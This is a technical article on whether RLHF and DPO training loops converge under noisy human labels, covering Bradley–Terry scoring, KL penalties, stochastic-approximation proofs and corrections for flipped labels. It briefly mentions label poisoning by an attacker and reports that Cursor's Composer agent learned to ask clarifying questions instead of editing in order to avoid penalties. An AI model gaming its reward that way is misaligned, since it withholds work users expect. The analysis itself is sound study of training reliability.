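# Convergence of AI Alignment Training under Noisy Human Feedback: What Stability Proofs Can and Cannot Guarantee

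## The feedback loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise it, such as a helpful reply or an accurate summary. The system acts, people judge its actions, and training updates the system based on those judgements. This cycle repeats, forming a feedback loop. Because each round of judgements affects the behaviour that people judge next, and people make mistakes, it is not obvious whether the system's behaviour ever settles, or where.

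The modern version dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips a second or two long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). One robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to collect. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that used human comparisons as its reward signal.

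### Sampling answers and collecting choices

A user asks a chat model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. A real policy covers an enormous number of responses, but to keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only two answers, each with a probability of one half. Answer A is long and confident and recommends a hot wash. Answer B is short and recommends cold water and blotting.

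The interface shows both answers to a user, who picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected data in nearly this form at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn of a conversation, paid workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful one. The loop uses comparisons instead of marks out of ten because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people compare more consistently than they score. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with absolute scores in their early experiments.

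People are also too slow and too expensive to judge everything that training generates, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would rate a response. The policy then trains against those predictions. This method let Christiano and colleagues train agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two answers is not a score, and something has to connect them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

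$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A gap of 0 gives an even split. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 100 users compare the two stain-removal answers and 73 pick A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With only ten users the estimate is much rougher, because a single vote can move it from 0.85 (seven votes for A) to 1.39 (eight votes). In practice one neural network predicts the scores for all prompts, so the labels on one prompt, including any errors, also shift the scores on others.

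Comparisons carry no information about absolute quality, so two excellent answers can produce the same labels as two terrible ones. Adding five points to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted choices. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states that the data identify the scores only up to a shift for each prompt.

The formula also allows for disagreement. At a gap of 1, it predicts that people will choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time, whether by mistake or because their tastes differ. But it can't represent a constant rate of careless errors, because the predicted share of these choices approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

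The Bradley–Terry curve fits real choices fairly well, within limits. Bai and colleagues plotted their reward models' accuracy in predicting people's preferences against the predicted gap in scores. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The fit holds for responses like those in the training data, but the predictions became unreliable when training pushed the policy towards much higher scores, which is one reason to keep collecting labels.

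### Updating the policy

With scores in hand, the obvious move is to make the policy produce whatever scores highest. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of a reference policy. The reference policy is often the model as it stood before preference training. For a prompt x and responses y, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

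where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of departing from it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policies agree.

In this example, answer A has a score of 1, answer B has a score of 0, the reference policy is the original even split, and β is 0.5. Three candidate policies compare as follows.

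| Probability of answer A | Average score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Always giving answer A earns the highest average score but does worse overall than the mixture, in which A's 88% share is exactly optimal. For any set of scores, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here that gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of A. Raising β to 1 reduces A's optimal share to 73%, while lowering it to 0.1 increases that share to more than 99.99%.

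Developers cannot compute this optimum directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Instead, they approach it through reinforcement learning, sampling responses and raising the probability of those that score well. The formula defines the optimum but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty also makes the best policy for given scores unique, which is useful to theorists. Without it, any mixture of two answers tied for the top score would be optimal.

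The KL penalty can be weak in practice. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100. The penalty was therefore typically less than 0.1 on the score scale, and a difference of 0.1 shifts a preference from 50% to about 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A theorem that needs a substantial β would hardly apply to that training run.

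Once the policy has changed, the loop samples new answers from it and starts again. The result then depends heavily on whether the reference policy stays fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that practical algorithms may penalise departures from the previous round's policy instead of from a fixed base model. With the same scores and β = 0.5 as before, a fixed reference policy keeps the optimum at 88% for answer A in every round. With a moving one, the optimum rises from 88% in the first round to 98% in the second and 99.8% in the third, so answer B gradually disappears even though the penalty is equally strong in each round.

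### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Each set of scores has one best policy, so given a policy, one can work out the scores for which it would be best. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term shared by all answers to that prompt. The shared term contains the sum that nobody can compute, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores. The chance of each human choice can then be calculated from the probabilities under the two policies, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the stain example, a policy that gives answer A 88% implies a score gap of 0.5 × ln 7.4, which is 1. That gap corresponds to a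 73–27 split among users, so this split leads to the same optimum as before. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reference policy and β, but trains one model instead of two that change together.

### Once, in rounds, or continuously

In the simplest arrangement, people compare outputs of the starting model once, and training uses that fixed set of labels, as in the original form of DPO. Strictly, this is one turn of the loop. The policy changes during training, but the labels still describe the starting model's outputs. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues compared a fixed set of labels with continued collection on text tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy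 trained with continued collection 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a given style, continued collection made no clear difference, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

Repeated rounds address this by labelling the current policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues did so roughly weekly for about five weeks, each time adding the new comparisons to the old and training a new reward model and policy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model at Meta, where each cycle included Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO. Theorists often study loops with fewer comparisons between updates. The online algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse collects a single comparison and then re-optimises the policy on all comparisons so far. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*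 (2024) instead assumes large batches between updates, because updating a language model takes substantial resources.

In continuous learning, the labels come from ordinary use. Cursor, a code editor company, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified example from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the best policy makes suggestions only when p exceeds 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

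Operators can supply the signal too. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, propose a system that recommends repairs in data-centre networks and learns from the engineers who oversee it. Each type of situation has a score R between 0 and 1. A "like" sets the target y to 1, an override sets it to 0, and neutral or skipped responses fall in between. The update is

$$R \leftarrow R + \eta\,(y - R)$$

with η as the step size. If R is 0.6 and η is 0.1, an override lowers the score to 0.54 and a like raises it to 0.64. There is no pair of answers here and no Bradley–Terry model, which makes this about the simplest feedback loop that one can analyse.

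User behaviour provides plenty of feedback, but it is hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues found signals such as thumbs-up reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators. A feedback loop can also form without a designed reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a setting in which people share the model outputs they like and the next model trains on those outputs. Their choices act as an implicit reward function, which developers may find difficult to control.

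### Three questions about any such loop

1. Does the loop settle?
2. Does it settle at the optimum of its own objective?
3. Is that point what people want?

A feedback loop may keep drifting. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive and that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if left alone, so they stabilised the loop from outside by changing the reward function.

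Convergence also does not guarantee an optimum. In repeated rounds, the policy generates the reward model's next training data, and the standard update ignores the policy's effect on that data. Gauthier and colleagues show that such a loop can reinforce the errors it exploits and converge to a suboptimal point.

The stain example passes both tests. With a fixed reference policy and β at 0.5, training settles at 88% for answer A, and no other policy does better on the objective. But answer A is bad advice, because hot water shrinks wool. The users who chose it liked its confidence and had not tried it out, and asking a million more of them would only measure the gap of 1 more precisely. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) models this kind of systematic error as a set of prompts on which the feedback is biased. Real labellers make similar errors. Bai and colleagues noticed that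 their workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

Testing the finished model on the same people does little to show whether their judgements capture what matters. Ziegler and colleagues warned that success with one's own labellers shows only that the system has fitted their judgements. A convergence proof has the same limit. Its premises concern scores, penalties, step sizes and noise, so its result applies to what people want only under the further assumption that the labels reflect what they want. The Bradley–Terry model can hide that assumption because the "true" score in its formula is whatever score best explains the choices, which makes the hot wash one point better by definition.

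## What convergence means when labels are noisy

The simplest feedback loop updates one score from one stream of labels. Gaikwad and Doke use such a loop for data-centre repairs, with the rule R ← R + η(y − R), where R is the score, y is the label and η is the step size. Suppose that engineers approve a certain repair 80% of the time (y = 1) and override it the other 20% (y = 0), and that each label is independent of the earlier ones. The labels then have a mean μ of 0.8 and a variance σ² of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The score starts at 0.5, and η is 0.1.

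### The noise floor of a fixed step

The only fixed point is 0.8, where the update leaves the score unchanged on average. The score still moves after reaching 0.8, because an approval there raises it by 0.02 and an override lowers it by 0.08. These changes balance on average only because approvals are four times as common.

Each label shrinks the gap between the expected score and 0.8 by a factor of 1 − η. The initial gap of 0.3 falls to about 0.1 after ten labels and to 0.0015 after fifty. The update is also a contraction, meaning it brings any two starting states closer by at least a fixed factor. If two copies of the score start at 0 and 1 and receive the same labels, the distance between them after t labels is 0.9^t, whatever the labels were, so the starting point soon has little effect on the score.

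The latest labels never stop mattering. The new score is 1 − η times the old score plus η times a fresh label. Since the fresh label is independent of the old score, the variances of the two parts add up:

$$V_{t+1} = (1-\eta)^2 V_t + \eta^2\sigma^2$$

The variance stops changing when the two sides agree, which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2-\eta}$$

With η = 0.1, this variance is 0.0084, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.09. This is the loop's noise floor. The error remains however long the loop runs, because each update reacts to noisy labels. Even after a million labels, the score is only as precise as a plain average of 19 labels, which has the same variance.

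Roberts introduced the same rule to industrial quality control in 1959 as the exponentially weighted moving average. Course notes from Montana State University, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, also derive how the variance approaches its floor. After i labels, it is 1 − (1 − η)^(2i) of its final value. With the η used here, it reaches 88% of that value after ten labels.

### What "converges" can mean

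This loop's expected score converges, meaning that the average over many separate runs approaches 0.8. This is a weak form of convergence, because a score that jumped between 0.6 and 1.0 forever, with equal chances, would also satisfy it.

The standard definitions are stricter. Convergence in mean requires the expected distance between R and μ to go to zero. Convergence in mean square requires the expected squared distance to go to zero, and squaring gives rare large errors more weight. With a fixed step, R converges in neither sense, because the variance approaches 0.0084 instead of zero.

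Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, the score in a single run eventually enters any band around 0.8, however narrow, and stays there. A developer who runs the loop once and deploys whatever version is current would want this. Mean-square convergence doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the score is 0.8 except that at step t it drops to zero with probability 1/t, independently of the past. Its expected squared error is 0.64/t, which goes to zero as t grows. But the expected number of drops between steps t and 2t is about 0.69, however large t is, so the drops never end.

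With a fixed step, the score converges to a neighbourhood, meaning that the expected squared distance settles at a small positive number instead of zero. The score can still move outside a small band. Five overrides in a row, which happen about once in 3,900 labels, lower a score from 0.8 to 0.47. A system that acted only on scores above 0.5 would then briefly stop recommending a repair that most engineers approve.

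### Shrinking the steps

One remedy is to take smaller steps as labels accumulate. With η = 1/t at the t-th label, R is the average of all labels so far. Its standard deviation is 0.04 after 100 labels and 0.004 after 10,000, and it keeps shrinking toward zero with more labels.

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives general conditions under which this succeeds. An experimenter can set a level, sees only a noisy response to it, and wants the level at which the average response equals a chosen value. One application in the paper uses yes-or-no responses like the labels here. To find the dose at which 80% of subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose by 0.2 of a step after each response and raises it by 0.8 of a step after each failure to respond. These moves cancel on average at the right dose, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the shape of the dose-response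 curve.

The step sizes must satisfy two conditions, now known as the Robbins–Monro conditions:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

The choice 1/t satisfies both, because its sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares is π²/6, or about 1.64.

The first condition gives the score enough total movement to reach its target from any starting point. Steps of 1/(t + 1)² violate it. They multiply the initial gap by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16, and so on. The product of all these factors is one half, so on average half the gap remains. A score that starts at 0.5 with a target of 0.8 therefore settles at 0.65 on average. It stops moving because the steps shrink too quickly, which may look the same as reaching the target.

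The second condition limits the total noise that enters. It is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Steps of 1/√t violate it, but the single score still converges in mean square because the noise floor for each step size shrinks along with the step. It converges more slowly, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 after 10,000 labels instead of 0.004.

### The proof as a shrinking distance

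Robbins and Monro proved convergence in mean square by following one number, the expected squared distance from the target. Call it b. For the single score, expanding the square gives

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - 2\eta_t b_t + \eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y_{t+1}-R_t)^2\right]$$

The middle term is the pull towards the target, and the last term is the error added by noise. Scores and labels both lie between 0 and 1, so the last expectation is at most 1.

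Over the whole run, the noise terms total at most the sum of the squared steps, which is finite. Since b can never be negative, the pull cannot remove more than the starting distance plus everything that noise added, so the sum of all the terms 2ηb is also finite. Because its total increases and total decreases are both finite, b must approach some limit. If that limit were positive, say 0.01, then from some point on b would exceed 0.005, and the pull terms would add up to at least 0.01 times the sum of the remaining steps. That sum is infinite, which contradicts the finite total, so the limit must be zero.

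The squared distance serves here as a Lyapunov function, which is never negative and is zero only at the target. Away from the target, the update lowers it on average, apart from the noise term. With such a function, one can prove convergence without working out the system's path, much as one can tell that a marble will end up at the bottom of a bowl without tracing its route.

Others later reached stronger conclusions from weaker premises. According to the history in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), Blum proved convergence with probability one, and Dvoretzky obtained both that and mean-square convergence in a much more general setting. The usual modern route is a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Write Z for the squared distance in one particular run. Given everything up to step t, its expected next value is

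$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] = (1+\eta_t^2)\,Z_t + \eta_t^2\sigma^2 - 2\eta_t Z_t$$

If the squared steps have a finite sum, the theorem implies that Z approaches a finite limit in almost every run and that the terms 2ηZ also have a finite sum. Because the steps themselves have an infinite sum, the limit can't be positive, as before.

*Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods* (Vidyasagar, 2022) calls this a "division of labor" and traces it to a 1965 paper by Gladyshev. The condition on squared steps keeps the iterates bounded, and the condition on the plain sum then makes them converge to the target. A score between 0 and 1 is bounded by definition, but a neural network's weights may not be, and many theorems assume that they are. Boundedness is even harder to prove for two coupled updates, and *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian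 Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a class of them.

*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) extends the theorem to allow noise terms whose sum is infinite, as long as their squares have a finite sum. The extended theorem guarantees only that the process almost surely approaches a bounded set, rather than a single point.

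### How long convergence takes

The Robbins–Monro conditions don't limit how long convergence takes. Steps of 0.1/t satisfy both conditions, so convergence is certain, but 24% of the starting error remains after a million labels. The sum of these steps grows so slowly that the guarantee is almost useless in practice. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) gives a rate of convergence that depends on how fast the sum of the steps diverges and how fast the sum of their squares converges.

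Newer theory often bounds the error after a run of a given length, and a fixed step size can be acceptable for that purpose. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound for temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of a policy. The bound holds with high probability for either decaying steps or a constant step whose size depends on the planned number of updates. It also covers the last iterate, which is the final estimate rather than an average over the run.

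The same idea works for the single score. With 1,000 labels to come, a constant step of 0.007 reduces the starting error about a thousandfold and leaves a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.013 for the plain average of those labels. The constant step's standard deviation is less than twice as large, which seems a modest drawback given that the step doesn't have to shrink.

Averaging the scores also removes the noise floor. Summing the update over T labels shows that the average score differs from the average label by at most 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1, that is at most 0.01 after 1,000 labels, even though the current score still fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.09. A proof that the average of all versions of a model converges can therefore be correct while the latest version, the one people use, keeps fluctuating.

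### A loss that never reaches zero

Someone watching this loop would probably plot its loss, the gap |y − R| between each new label and the score. Suppose R has converged to exactly 0.8. An approval then gives a loss of 0.2 and an override a loss of 0.8, so the expected loss is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

The expected loss, |y − R|, stays at 0.32 forever. The noise floor doesn't change this figure, because for labels of 0 and 1 the expected loss is linear in R, so R's fluctuations around 0.8 cancel out. Under Gaikwad and Doke's convergence theorem, R approaches the mean label and |y − R| goes to zero. Both can be true only if the labels for a situation eventually stop varying.

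A score of 1 would reduce the expected absolute loss from 0.32 to 0.2, because it has no error on the approvals and an error of 1 on the overrides. The median of the labels, which is 1 here, minimises the expected absolute loss. The mean minimises the expected squared loss, which is 0.16 at R = 0.8 and 0.20 at R = 1. The update moves R in proportion to y − R, so it descends the squared loss. Whether the loop settles at the optimum of its objective therefore depends on whether we take that objective to be the absolute loss or the squared loss. A rule that moved R up or down by the same amount after every label, regardless of the gap, would instead move the score toward the median, which is 1. A repair with 80% approval would then get the same score as one with 99%.

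The loss that remains after convergence mostly measures disagreement among the labels. If a share p of labels are approvals, a fully converged score R has an expected absolute loss of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 at 95% approval and 0.50 at an even split. Comparing losses between situations therefore reveals little about where the loop has learned well. A better check is to collect a fresh batch of labels and compare their average with R.

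### Dependent labels and missing labels

All of these proofs require the noise to average to zero given everything that has happened so far. For a single score with independent labels, this is almost automatic because μ is defined as the labels' mean. The assumption can fail when the target is something other than that mean, such as the fraction of repairs that are correct. If engineers approve 80% of these repairs but only 60% are correct, R still converges to 0.8 rather than 0.6.

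Labels are also often not independent, for instance when a strict engineer handles a whole shift. Suppose neighbouring labels have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step apart. The score still centres on 0.8, but its standard deviation rises from 0.09 to 0.15, because ten correlated labels carry less information than ten independent ones. The proof must change too, because an approval now makes another approval more likely, so the noise no longer averages zero given the past. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) handles this kind of noise by converting it into noise that does. The paper uses Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to formalise the convergence of Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action.

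A less obvious assumption is that every situation keeps receiving labels. Each situation has its own score, and if a situation arises only five times, its score will on average have moved from 0.5 to 0.62, well short of 0.8. Theorems about infinitely many updates don't apply to situations that arise so rarely.

The loop can also stop collecting the labels it needs to correct itself. Suppose the system recommends a repair only while its score is at least 0.5, and engineers label only what it recommends. With η = 0.1, seven overrides in a row push even a score of 1 below 0.5. Such a run is certain to happen eventually, and on average it takes fewer than 100,000 labels. After that, the system never recommends the repair again, so it gets no labels that could correct the score. The loop therefore settles, with probability one, on rejecting a repair that 80% of engineers approve. Steps of 1/t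 carry a similar risk at the start, because the first label has a one in five chance of being an override, which would set the score to zero.

The usual fix is exploration. If the system makes the recommendation in one of every twenty cases regardless of its score, it keeps receiving labels and the convergence proof applies again. But even that much exploration may be unacceptable when a bad repair is dangerous.

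### When preferences drift

The last premise is that μ stays constant. Suppose a new policy at the data centre cuts approval of the repair from 80% to 40%. The table shows how noisy the score is before the change, and how many labels it takes after the change for the expected score to come within 0.05 of the new rate.

| Step size | Standard deviation at a steady 80% | Labels needed after the change |
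|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 207 |
| 1/t, change after 1,000 labels | 0.01 | 7,000 |

The most precise score is also the slowest to respond when preferences change. If they change after a thousand labels, steps of 1/t give each of those outdated labels the same weight as each new one, and the longer the loop has run, the more slowly the score adjusts. The shrinking steps that allow the score to converge when preferences are fixed also prevent it from tracking them when they change.

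For gradual change one can work out the best compromise. Let μ wander at random, with a standard deviation of δ per label, and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. For small steps, the expected squared error is then approximately

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\delta^2}{2\eta}$$

The first term, the noise floor, grows with the step size, while the second, the error from lagging behind changing preferences, shrinks. The typical error is smallest where the two terms are equal, at η = δ/σ. If δ is 0.004 and σ is 0.4, the best step size is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.04. A step size ten times larger or smaller raises the typical error to 0.09. No step size brings the error to zero. Choosing well also requires an estimate of how fast preferences change, which takes many labels because a few surprising overrides could reflect either drift or noise.

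Fixed steps can do better than shrinking steps even when preferences are stable. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* gives examples, including an application to computer Go, in which an algorithm that keeps tracking does better than one that converges, although the problem itself never changes. The same can happen with the single score. Suppose the day shift approves 95% of these repairs and the night shift 65%, both supply equal numbers of labels, the system keeps one score for both, and nothing about the data centre changes. A score with shrinking steps converges to 0.80 and is then wrong by 0.15 on every shift. If each shift supplies hundreds of labels, a score with η = 0.1 gets close to the current shift's approval rate early in the shift and then varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.05 by day and 0.11 by night.

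Two separate scores would be better still, but a system can't keep a score for every distinction that matters. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues more generally that a stationary environment can look nonstationary to a learner with limited capacity. Such a learner typically keeps falling short of the best possible performance, whereas in more traditional theory the shortfall shrinks to zero.

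## Random labelling errors and how to correct for them

Scores fitted to comparisons reproduce the mistakes in the recorded labels, just as an average of engineers' approvals does. If the mistakes are random and developers know how common they are, developers can cancel their effect on average, but they need more labels to do so. The simplest case is a set of comparisons, collected once, in which some labels are reversed.

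A label can favour the answer with the lower hidden score for four reasons. The annotator may prefer that answer, which is not a mistake and which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. The annotator may have misclicked or stopped reading, which could happen at about the same rate on any pair. The annotator may have made a mistake that is more common on certain inputs, such as long technical answers that few annotators can check. Or an attacker who can change a limited number of labels may have reversed this one deliberately. These cases cannot be told apart from a single label, but they need different remedies, and a good remedy for random slips can make an attack much worse.

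### How much annotators disagree

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) had six people compare the same 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. The other five had an agreement score (Krippendorff's α) of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both preferred one answer, they agreed fairly well.

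Two other recent studies found similar disagreement. For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels per item. All three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Uniform guessing would have produced 6%, 56% and 38%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

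These figures mix mistakes with differences in taste. Asking the same person twice removes the differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time, but only 59% of the time when their original preference was slight.

Even this 68% agreement doesn't measure the error rate. Ignoring ties and treating all pairs alike, two answers would agree 68% of the time if each independently favoured the same side 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The participants could have mild preferences and make no mistakes, or firm preferences and a 20% error rate. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but any such figure depends on how much of the disagreement one counts as error.

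### What a constant flip rate does

Let P be the chance that people would choose answer A over answer B if nobody made mistakes, and let each label flip with probability ε, independently of everything else. A recorded choice of A is then either a true choice of A that did not flip or a true choice of B that did:

$$P_{\text{recorded}} = P(1-\varepsilon) + (1-P)\,\varepsilon = P + (1-2P)\,\varepsilon$$

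If P is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The distance from an even split shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, a factor of 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so A stays ahead. When ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

The flips leave the responses in the same order but shrink the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores. That gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Liang and colleagues similarly prove for DPO that the policy that best fits the flipped data reproduces the recorded preference instead of the true one. With an even reference policy and β at 0.5, the optimal share for A drops from 94% to 82%. Training can converge to this policy, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not change it.

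Lowering β does not fix this, because it magnifies all gaps in the same proportion, while the flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. When ε is 0.2, the recorded share can never exceed 80%, however strong the true preference. A true preference of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.60, which the flips reduce to 1.35, a loss of about 70%. A gap of 1.39 loses slightly less than half. A policy trained on these labels therefore underestimates how bad the worst answers are.

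### A loss that cancels the flips

Preference training minimises a loss. For each pair, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If the model currently gives A an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 when the label is A and 1.61 when it is B. An occasional label flipped from A to B therefore raises the average loss and pulls the model towards B.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this pull. For every pair they compute the loss L for the label as recorded and the loss for the same label reversed, and combine them:

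$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the true choice is A, so the label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. In the average over both cases, the L(B) terms cancel and the coefficients of L(A) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The correction divides by this factor, so the expected corrected loss equals L(A), the loss on the clean label, and the corrected loss is therefore unbiased.

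With the numbers above and ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.24 for a right label and 2.07 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.22, the same as the clean loss. If 68 of 100 labels favour A, the corrected loss is smallest when the model gives A a probability of (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, which restores the original gap of 1.39.

An earlier method, conservative DPO, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, and omits the division. It treats each label as slightly uncertain, which makes the model more cautious. On the same 68 labels, it reduces the gap further, from 0.75 to 0.44. Another option is to include the error rate in the predicted choice probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. That is a flip rate of 5%, since half of random answers are right. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the resulting loss is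 biased too, although for a single pair with plenty of labels and the right ε, its minimum is also at 0.8.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the sampling noise along with the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same bound requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The table shows this multiple and the multiple needed to estimate a single preference of P = 0.8 as precisely as clean labels would.

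| Flip rate | Recorded preference | Inferred gap without correction | Labels needed for the same bound | Labels needed for one pair at P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 | 39 |

The last column is higher because flips also make the labels more variable. A 68–32 split has more variance than an 80–20 split, but the bound assumes the same worst-case variance at every flip rate. The familiar multiples of 2.8 and 25 are therefore ratios of two upper bounds, and the actual increase in the number of labels needed can be greater.

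The full bound contains more than this factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is at most

$$\frac{C}{s\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; C'B\sqrt{\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{s\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}+\alpha_1\alpha_2 B}$$

n is the number of labels, d the number of parameters, B a limit on their size, and C and C′ are constants. The bound measures distance mainly along directions where the compared answers differ, and λ adds some weight to all the others. The factor s is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest gap the premises allow. If gaps can reach 5, the slope is 0.0066, and dividing by it makes the bound about 150 times larger.

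The first term vanishes as labels accumulate, but the second may not. The constants α₁ and α₂ limit the slope and curvature of the policy's scores as functions of its parameters. In a log-linear policy, the scores are weighted sums of fixed features, so α₂ is zero and the second term contains only λ, which can be chosen to shrink as n grows. In a neural network, α₂ is positive, and the second term remains however many labels there are. Chowdhury and colleagues say that the error will not vanish for neural policies. Their guarantee of a near-optimal average reward, which they present for log-linear policies, also requires the starting model's answers to cover all the relevant features.

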